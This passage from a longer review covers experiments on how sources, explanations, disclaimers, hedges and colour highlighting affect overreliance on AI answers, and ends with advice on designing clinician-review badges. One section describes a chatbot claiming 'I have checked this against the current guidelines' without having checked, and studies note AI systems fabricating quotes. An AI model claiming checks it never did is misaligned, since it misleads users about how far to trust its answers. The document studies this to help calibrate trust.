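| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

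Without sources, d′ was negative, meaning people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 without an explanation and by about 0.3 with one, but barely changed people's general readiness to agree. Explanations mostly increased that readiness, much like the green tick on the imaginary health site.

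The improvement was real but limited, since people with sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. They opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The next table shows how often people reached the right answer:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
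| Sources shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source did best, especially when the AI was wrong. This may be partly because careful people click more, so the table probably overstates the benefit of clicking. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source still accepted its answer in 63% of cases.

Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves, so readers could spot the error without checking another source. Theta's explanation for the question about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, a share of about half, but still concluded that the answer was yes. Agreement with the wrong answer was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

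### Why the experiments disagree

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Read answers about policy and public problems | Ask any question | Find the right answer to a factual question |
| Main measure | Ratings of trust and willingness to share | Rating of trust | Agreement with right and wrong answers |
| Bad references | Invented, broken or otherwise invalid | Pages about other subjects | None |
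| Checking | More clicks than without references | Hovered for 10% of cited answers | Opened a source for 26% of answers that had one |

The effect a study finds depends a good deal on what it measures. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Their confidence in their own final answer also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43, but their agreement with Theta's wrong answers fell by ten percentage points. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they might have reported that sources inflate trust in wrong answers. Some people were probably impressed by links they didn't open, while others used the links to catch the mistake.

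The task also gave Kim and colleagues' participants more reason to check. They had to commit to an answer, and they could settle the question about Brazil in a minute with a population table, whereas no single web page will settle whether gun control reduces crime.

Most important, the sources in that experiment were good enough to expose the errors. The researchers produced the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to argue for them, but added links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding that it contradicted the AI, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer for this reason. An invented reference gives readers no source to check the claim against. A dead link shows them that the citation is bad, but the claim may still be true. If an AI system copies its mistake from the web page it cites, opening the page will make the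 mistake more convincing.

The same citations could help in one setting and do harm in another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60% of readers accept a wrong answer without a citation, 65% accept it with a citation they don't open, and 30% accept it after opening a cited page that contradicts it. Citations then reduce acceptance of wrong answers only if more than about 14% of readers open them. If half of the wrong answers instead cite a page with the same mistake, and 75% of readers who open that page accept the answer, citations help only if more than 40% of readers open them.

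Rates like that are unusual. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which tested several chatbots, people checked references most with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy but didn't make participants feel they needed to check them. When participants did check, they often went to the same sources as the AI, which can't reveal mistakes in those sources.

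Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. This is consistent with the low click rates, because even someone who checks one answer in ten verifies answers some of the time.

### Showing the passage or giving a verdict

If readers won't open sources, software can show them the relevant passage to judge for themselves, or another AI system can check whether the source supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in an experiment with 162 people. Participants judged 15 pieces of information that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the items were wrong.

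One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read an AI-written explanation of whether the article supported it. Irons and colleagues report overall acceptance and accuracy, from which the approximate rates for right and wrong answers follow:

| | Full article | Three passages | AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
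| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.2 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The AI's verdict made people much more likely to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People who saw the verdict accepted about three times as many wrong answers as those who saw the passages, but they rejected almost no right answers, so overall accuracy was similar in all three groups (81–86%). The AI that supplied the answers was wrong equally often for every group, but people who saw the verdict trusted that AI more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those who saw the passages and 4.1 among those who saw the full article.

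This check was weak, however. The researchers told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", but they used the same model, GPT-OSS:20b, to extract the original answers and write the explanations. They also asked it to justify each answer, not to look for errors. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, but it must often have defended the mistake. An independent checker told to find errors would probably do better. The experiment is therefore little guide to how good automatic checking could be, but it does show how readily people accept a fluent explanation they believe comes from a check.

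A verdict could still be the best choice for some work. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did here, they would make about 5 mistakes per 100 answers with the verdict, 10 with the full article and 16 with the passages. Those mistakes would include accepting about 3 wrong answers with the verdict, but only about 1.3 with the full article. On these figures, the full article is better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is likely for medical data but doubtful for a list of places where ecologists have used camera traps.

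The groups differed most on answers that were lists or summaries. People shown the passages tended to reject these answers, while people shown the verdict tended to accept them. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a reader needs to confirm a summary. Irons and colleagues consider passages a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple facts, but readers may still need the whole source for complex answers.

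### Colour-coded quotes

An automatic check is more useful when its result differs from one item to the next. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for each quote in the document the AI system cites. It underlines the quote in green if the wording matches closely, yellow if partly and red if hardly at all. Twenty-six creative professionals worked on climate stories with this tool and with a version that had numbered citations but no underlines.

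Participants' trust averaged 5.11 out of 7 with the coloured underlines and 4.58 without them. They also hovered over citations about 21 times each, compared with about 3 in the plain version, but 525 of the 555 hovers were over the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. They opened an average of 2.6 source documents with the underlines and 1.8 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.256). Only looks of under 30 seconds increased significantly, from about 0.3 to 1.3 per person.

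The colours directed attention to the right places. People who hovered over both kinds of underline did so about 3.2 times for each yellow or red one and 0.9 times for each green one. The researchers examined all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 (94%) were wrong. The AI system had made up 37 of these and attributed another 36 to the wrong source.

Some of the extra trust may have been justified, since about 94% of the 1,340 quotes were green. But Xu, Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether people kept the bad quotes out of their stories, which would have shown whether they relied on the tool appropriately. The version with underlines also let people click on a quote to jump to its place in the document, so the colours may not be the only cause of the extra trust.

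A green underline, like a valid Content Credential, doesn't show that the content is right, since the document may be wrong or out of date. One participant called the tool's answers about hydrogen "misleading and not factually correct", and another complained about old sources.

### When a model says that it has checked

A chatbot may end an answer by saying, "I have checked this against the current guidelines." This is a verification label, because it tells the reader that a system has checked the content. But the same model that wrote the answer also wrote the label, and it can do so without having opened any guidelines. The reader can't tell from the statement alone whether the check happened.

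Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users and showed them designs with a confidence rating under a chatbot's answer. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the checking: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another thought that a link made it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research". The designs contained no explicit statement that the AI had verified its answer. Such a statement would presumably encourage the same conclusion, and people who believe it have a sensible reason to skip their own check.

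The effect may be modest, though. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence rating, some with icons for sources, and some with icons and a phrase such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". These additions had only small effects on how people rated the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever version they saw. Outside an experiment, nobody tells most users whether the answer was right, so a false impression can last.

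A notice that an answer has been checked is informative when it appears much more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and writes "I have checked this" on 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer with that sentence is right about 81% of the time, so readers should give the sentence almost no weight. Suppose instead that the app displays "matches the source" only after separate software has compared the answer with the cited page, and that this notice appears on 85% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer with the notice is right about 94% of the time.

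Apps can also display a record of what the system did, such as "searched 40 websites". This record is more dependable when it comes from the software's log than when the model describes its own work. But a record of more work doesn't always mean a better answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested AI systems that write research reports with citations and found that more searching made the cited facts less accurate, while surface measures of citation quality stayed about the same.

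## Warnings and disclaimers on AI answers

An app can warn readers that an AI answer may be wrong even when nobody has checked it. Most chatbots do this with a standing disclaimer, a sentence such as "may contain mistakes" that accompanies every answer. A selective warning appears only where there is some reason to expect an error. For example, an app can colour a doubtful number red. The "False" stamps on headlines and the "misleading" notices on fake images were also selective warnings.

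### How a notice on every answer could help

A standing disclaimer can't show which answer is wrong, because it appears on all of them, but it could still help by prompting people to check. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 health answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the person spots every error in the answers they check:

| | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 10, picked at random | 2 | 18 |
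| Standing disclaimer | 20, picked at random | 4 | 16 |
| Selective warning on 15 wrong answers and 8 right ones | The 23 with a warning | 15 | 5 |

Here the disclaimer doubles checking and so doubles the number of errors caught. The person doesn't reject any right answers, because checking confirms that they are right. With the selective warning, the person catches almost four times as many errors as with the disclaimer, for about the same work. But five of the 77 answers without a warning are wrong, and the person has good reason to trust all 77, since 94% of them are right.

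A disclaimer might be more useful if it made people read more critically and check whatever looked odd, and less useful if they just trusted every answer less without checking anything.

### A disclaimer that lowered belief only in errors

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a standing disclaimer on 419 Americans. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of a set of general questions: one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a blatant fabrication. For example, the three answers about the sun's colour seen from space were white, pale violet and neon green. Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a five-point scale. About half saw a notice, modelled on ChatGPT's own, with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

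| Answer | Rating without the notice | Rating with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice lowered belief in both kinds of fabrication but didn't change belief in the correct answers, as we'd expect if it made people examine the answers more closely.

The effect was small, though. People recognised about 32% of the subtle fabrications with the notice and 25% without it, and the notice made no significant difference to how often they liked or shared fabricated answers. The conditions also favoured the notice, because two-thirds of the answers were false and the researchers had asked the model to make things up. Someone who reads a real chatbot's answers more carefully will find far fewer errors, and most of those will probably be subtle.

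### A disclaimer against two more elaborate aids

Bo and colleagues tested whether a disclaimer changes what people do with AI advice. They gave 400 Americans two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and two photographs of jars, one with 403 chickpeas and one with 856 jellybeans, and asked how many each jar held. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again, with a small bonus for good answers. On the LSAT questions the advice was right half the time. One group saw the plain advice, and each of the others saw it with one change:

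- a disclaimer after every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information"
- pink or red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an implicit answer, meaning an argument that never named the option it supported, or a calculation for the jar with the last step missing

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when their own first answer had been different, with d′ and c calculated from those rates:

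| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced overreliance. People who saw them also followed right advice less often, but that drop could be due to chance. Both overreliance and underreliance fell with the disclaimer. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow harmful advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). It was also the only condition in which people gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice.

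The evidence is too weak to conclude that a one-sentence disclaimer works better than more elaborate designs. The LSAT result rests on two questions and was the only significant one among 12 tests of the ratio across both tasks. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for the number of tests. The groups' final answers were also about equally accurate.

In the jar task, no intervention improved the ratio. People who saw the disclaimer adopted harmful estimates almost completely in 21% of cases, compared with 32% for plain advice. They also adopted helpful estimates less often (39% compared with 47%), though this difference was not significant. This pattern looks more like general caution. The implicit answer led many people to ignore the advice, probably because they had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved even slightly towards a helpful estimate fell from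 91% to 67%.

### Red numbers that people could check

Highlighting worked much better in a shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 Americans to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of three rounds, participants used an AI search tool to find out which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. The tool was mostly right in the first two rounds, but its first reply in the third often contained a wrong measurement. One group saw plain text. A second saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green.

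In the third round, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy was high in all three groups in the first two rounds, so the colours didn't discourage people from relying on correct answers. The colours also didn't significantly change people's ratings of the tool's reliability.

The gain came mostly from follow-up questions, which the colours prompted mainly when there was an error to find. Among people who saw the colours and began by asking the tool to compare the two vehicles directly, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second round, when the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up in either round, although all 19 got the third one wrong.

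The researchers made errors easy to spot and fix by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third round. Red marks therefore tended to fall on errors, and a second query usually fixed them. In real use, a model may assign high confidence to a wrong number, which would then be marked green, or it may repeat the error when the user asks again.

Still, the SUV task can usefully be compared with the LSAT questions in Bo and colleagues' study, because both studies based their highlighting on the model's probabilities. In the SUV task, the red marks fell on the numbers that decided the answer, which people could look up. In the LSAT questions, they fell on words in an argument. A model can give a word a low probability just because several other words would have worked equally well, and participants didn't know how the highlighting worked. They also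 had to answer without outside help, so someone who doubted a red word could only reconsider it.

### Colour on every phrase

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of marking which parts of an answer a source supports. In two experiments with 208 IBM employees, participants saw a question, an AI answer and a source text they were told to treat as true. In the first experiment, the question was about Beyoncé's films, and about half the answer was wrong. Participants rated the plain answer and then six marked versions. Some versions coloured every phrase or word, from red for unsupported to green for supported. Some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some showed numerical scores.

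People liked best the version that coloured every phrase. In the first experiment, they also rated it easier to check than the plain answer (4.74 against 4.29 on a seven-point scale). In the second, which used questions about medicine and human resources, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Colouring every word made longer answers harder to check, which suggests that the size of the marked unit matters as much as the colour.

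In Do and colleagues' first experiment, trust in the AI system rose from 2.63 to between 3.21 and 3.62, depending on the design, even though half of the answer was wrong. Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust. The rise that Do and colleagues found may be justified, because a system that accurately marks its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't, and participants may have been rating the answer and its markings together. But the study didn't test whether participants found more errors or avoided using the wrong parts, so it can't show whether the extra trust was appropriate.

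Do and colleagues argue that the markings calibrate trust, because people who had thought the plain answer was accurate then trusted the system less, while people who had thought it inaccurate trusted it more. They may be right, but only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other had thought the plain answer was accurate. People who first give an unusually high or low rating also tend to give a more average one the next time, with or without markings. The factuality scores were also better than most real ones would be, because the researchers wrote them by hand in the first experiment and calculated them from a known correct answer in the second.

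### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also include the warning in its answer. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the web. Some had no AI, and the rest saw answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the AI answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

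People in the first-person group gave the right answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% of those who saw no hedges. The improvement with the impersonal wording was smaller and not statistically significant. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given that the AI's answers were no more accurate than chance.

The next table separates right and wrong AI answers. The figures come from an exploratory analysis that estimated the "no hedges" row separately, so comparisons with that row are rough.

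| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

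Hedges reduced acceptance of right answers by 3 points with the first-person wording and by about 12 with the impersonal one. Acceptance of wrong answers fell more, by 8 and 15 points, but the d′ column shows that hedges made people more cautious without clearly helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge couldn't have been much help in judging a particular answer.

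The first-person group also accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge (56% against 67%). Unless this difference is due to chance, seeing an AI occasionally express doubt may have made people more careful with all of its answers. In tests of warnings on headlines, people instead believed the unmarked headlines more.

Putting hedges mostly on wrong answers would help a little. If the first-person hedge appeared on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and people reacted as they did here, they would accept 92% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. For hedges to help much more, people would have to react to them more strongly, such as by running a second query, as participants did when they saw red numbers in the SUV task. Hedges did lead people to search more. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged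 answers and 23% of the others.

First-person hedges have a commercial drawback, because people who saw them were less willing to use the system again than people who saw no hedges (2.91 versus 3.25 out of 5). They didn't think the system was significantly less trustworthy, however.

### Screenshots and intentions

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over, a group that most of this research leaves out (*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*). Participants saw two screenshots of chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about sleep and fatigue. For half of them, the screenshots included a panel that advised checking the answer with authoritative sources or professionals, along with labels such as "authoritative source A".

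| | Plain screenshots | With the safety cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened an optional source panel | 27% | 42% |

The rise in the intention to verify was statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and in opening the panel were not. The cues didn't make the answers harder to understand, which matters because a third of participants needed help to complete the survey.

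Yu and colleagues also report an improvement in "trust calibration". Their index subtracts the intention to verify from the intention to rely, and a lower score counts as better. But neither answer contained a planted error, so a lower score might mean people had become too wary of sound advice. Yu and colleagues say the index isn't a definitive measure of correct calibration. The source labels are also a problem because they didn't refer to real sources. The trial tested them together with the advice to verify, so we can't tell whether they helped, did nothing or made the answers seem better supported than they were.

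### Whether people keep noticing

People may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day. Hospital staff can learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, a problem called alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues warn that their disclaimer might stop working for the same reason, and suggest that it may suit new users or occasional sessions best. They didn't test this, and each participant saw the disclaimer only four times. Nahar and colleagues' participants saw theirs 18 times in about 15 minutes. Neither study followed anyone through weeks of ordinary use, so there is no good estimate of how long a chatbot disclaimer's benefit lasts.

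Research on computer security suggests that people may pay less attention to a disclaimer once they have seen it before. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people viewing security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Warnings that kept changing in appearance held attention better. A chatbot could vary its disclaimer in the same way.

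Ignoring a disclaimer can also be a reasonable response to experience. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, someone who checks every answer will find nothing wrong in 49 checks out of 50. Selective warnings also become less useful as chatbots become more accurate, because a larger share of the warnings appear on right answers. In the example at the start of this section, the warning appeared on 75% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and 15 of the 23 warnings were justified. If the chatbot were right 98% of the time, only about one in eight of the same warnings would be justified. As models improve, their warnings must therefore get better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones to remain worth reading.

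### How often chatbots give medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become rare in AI answers, so users now have few to get used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. Over the whole period, disclaimers were rarest, at 2.5% of answers, on questions about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be serious.

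Another study seems to show the reverse. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a professional.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model isn't a doctor or can't give medical advice, and deliberately left out "consult your doctor", which is what Reis and colleagues counted. The patients in the Reis study also described undiagnosed symptoms, for which seeing a doctor is a natural suggestion, whereas many of the questions in the Sharma study were general. By 2025, models seem to have mostly dropped the statement that they aren't doctors, while still advising people with symptoms to see a doctor.

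The second habit is probably more useful, because it tells people what to do. All four models also gave firmer advice when the symptoms were more urgent. However, urgency isn't the same as the risk of error. A chatbot can be right about a heart attack and wrong about a rash, so readers will be misled if they judge the reliability of the rest of the answer by the firmness of the referral.

Rates for medical images vary even more:

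- In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* (2026), GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found one in at most 11.7% of the same model's answers about mammograms, with a similar definition.
- *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on low back pain. Overall, 82.8% of answers to text questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had one on none of the image questions.

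The measured rate of medical disclaimers in AI answers therefore depends heavily on the question, the model and the definition of a disclaimer. Newer models have since replaced all the models named here, so the rate for the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

An AI model may give disclaimers often without attaching them to the answers most likely to cause harm. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, described ten eye problems to the two models, five times each, and judged which answers could cause harm. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often an eye problem received a disclaimer and how often it received a potentially harmful answer. DeepSeek also gave disclaimers significantly more often than ChatGPT-4o, although fewer of its answers were potentially harmful (38%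 against 50%, not a significant difference). Ten cases are too few to rule out a weak link, but a patient could not have used these disclaimers to identify the potentially harmful answers.

### Whether disclaimers mainly protect the company

A common objection is that disclaimers exist to shift responsibility from the company to the user. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) gives this some support. When researchers asked four chatbots for homeopathic remedies, refusals clustered by date and chatbot and had little to do with the health complaint. The paper suggests that medical disclaimers may be needed to protect companies from liability, but that using them so inconsistently is unlikely to improve trust or health. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants also saw hedges as a way to avoid responsibility, and one thought the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve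 it of responsibility".

The decline in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues found may not count against the objection. A company that wanted legal cover would presumably keep its disclaimers, but the study would have missed any shown only in the app, because it reached the models through programming interfaces, which return just the model's text. A company could drop the disclaimer from its answers, which makes them more pleasant to read, and keep a fixed notice beside the chat box.

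A notice can help regardless of why a company wrote it. Nahar and colleagues tested a notice based on ChatGPT's and found that it reduced belief in fabrications without reducing belief in correct answers.

The stronger part of the objection is that many people can't do the checking that a disclaimer calls for. In Shekar and colleagues' study, laypeople could barely tell good medical answers from poor ones, which is what they would need to do to follow a disclaimer like "check important information". If Nahar and colleagues' results carried over to a real chatbot, its disclaimer would help users catch about 7 more of every 100 subtle errors. Users would still miss 68, and the company could use the disclaimer to argue that it had warned them.

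## Designing labels against overreliance

A health service can do some of the checking that its patients can't do well themselves, but it has to label accurately what it has done. Suppose a service has published AI answers to 10,000 questions, and its clinicians have time to review 2,000. One of the reviewed answers gives the normal ranges for a liver blood test. The badge on that answer will help only if people notice and understand it, the service applies such badges accurately and widely, the badge bears on whether the answer is right, and people adjust their reliance in proportion. The service can plan for each of these conditions.

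### What users see

People are most likely to notice the badge directly above the answer, in type of the same size. The words "checked by a doctor" would leave them guessing what the doctor did, so a better badge might read:

> Dr Nadia Khan, a liver specialist, checked the ranges and the follow-up advice against our laboratory's guidance on 12 November 2026. They apply to adults who are not pregnant.

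The badge's last sentence leaves readers the one check that only they can do, which is whether the answer fits their own case.

If the answer also has a paragraph on diet that Dr Khan didn't read, users will probably assume that the badge covers it. The service could mark each sentence separately, but that would make long answers hard to read. It is simpler to badge an answer only when the reviewer has checked every claim that could change what a patient does. The service should also store the review as a signed record tied to the exact text, like a Content Credential, so that the badge disappears if anyone edits the answer.

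Answers without a badge need a notice saying they haven't been checked. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, people stopped taking a missing warning as a sign that a headline was true once they could tell which headlines nobody had checked.

| State of the answer | What users see |
|---|---|
| Checked | The reviewer's name, the claims checked and the date |
| Not checked | "AI wrote this answer. No clinician has checked it." |
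| Failed the check | No answer, only a link to the advice line, until a clinician has corrected it |
| Check out of date | "This answer is waiting for a new check", without the old reviewer's name |
| Corrected | What was wrong, between which dates, and what to do if you acted on it |

If 2,000 of a service's 10,000 answers receive 70% of all visits, reviewing only those 2,000 means most visitors will see a checked answer. The service should therefore start with the answers that people read most, and with those where a mistake would be most dangerous, even if few people read them.

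To show people how far to trust a checked answer, the service also needs an audit, in which a second clinician rechecks a random sample of checked answers without knowing who approved them. If the second clinician finds mistakes in 21 of 300, the error rate is 7%, give or take about three percentage points. The service can publish that figure beside the badge, along with the rate for unchecked answers. The audit would also reveal whether reviewers had become careless.

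### When the badge lapses

Experiments on labels have mostly lasted minutes, so designers have to use their own judgement about when a badge should end. A model update matters if the system writes a new answer for each user. Dr Khan would then have reviewed only one of many possible texts, and her badge shouldn't appear on the others. If the service stores the text she approved and shows it to everyone, a model update doesn't affect the badge. A new clinical guideline or a confirmed complaint should end the badge in either case.

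Badges also need a time limit, because medical advice goes out of date without anyone editing it. Suppose 95% of answers are right just after the check, and 1% of the right ones go out of date each month. After n months, the share still right is

$$0.95 \times 0.99^{n}$$

The accuracy of badged answers falls below 90% after a little over five months and reaches 80% after about 17. If the AI's fresh, unchecked answers are right 80% of the time, an answer with a 17-month-old badge is no more likely to be right than a fresh, unchecked one. A service that wants its badged answers to be at least 90% right should let the badge lapse after five months. Badges on answers about drug doses will need a shorter limit than those on answers about anatomy.

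When someone finds an error in a checked answer, the service should keep a correction at the top of the page for as long as anyone might still be acting on the mistake, and it should contact people who saved the answer. Quietly replacing the text protects new readers but not the patient who read the old range last week and cancelled an appointment.

### Making checks cheaper

The service can also help people check answers, either by warning them that mistakes happen or by making the check easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies with this problem in mind. Such an advisor is an AI system that people reasonably take to be giving information on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's chatbot. The review separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it) from reliance.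 People can be sceptical without checking, or check and still miss the error.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Features that made checking easier, such as links to sources, worked more reliably. Telling people where an AI system tends to fail also looked promising, so "this system sometimes gives adult ranges for children" may be a better warning than "may contain mistakes".

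This evidence is only suggestive. Few of the studies involved a real organisation's chatbot, and the finding on sources comes mainly from Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions.

There is a good reason to expect the same result elsewhere, though. Someone who weighs costs and benefits will check an answer if

$$p \times s \times L > t$$

Here p is how likely the user thinks the answer is to be wrong, s is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the time lost by acting on a wrong answer, and t is the time a check takes. Suppose a user thinks 5% of answers are wrong, a check reveals half of all errors, and a wrong answer would waste two hours. Checking is worth three minutes (0.05 × 0.5 × 120). If finding and reading the guideline takes ten minutes, the user won't check. A warning that doubles p to 10% makes the check worth six minutes, which is still too little.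 Putting the relevant passage beside the answer cuts the check to one minute, which makes it worthwhile even without the warning.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In hard mazes, where checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Simpler explanations reduced it further, as did a larger payment for accuracy. Mazes are a favourable case for explanations because anyone can see whether a route reaches the exit. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is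 harder to corroborate.

For the liver answer, the service could show the matching row of the laboratory's table next to each range. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that people checked such passages faster than a full article. However, they excluded people who rarely opened the supporting information, so their results show how well people check, not whether they will check at all. The row should therefore be visible without a click. It should also be the source's own text rather than another AI's verdict on it. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which automating the search for information usually helped people, while automating the decision made them worse at catching errors.

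A service that provides AI output has a legal reason to do more than warn people. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Making people think first

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people answer or pause before they see advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and choose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the questions. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

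| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
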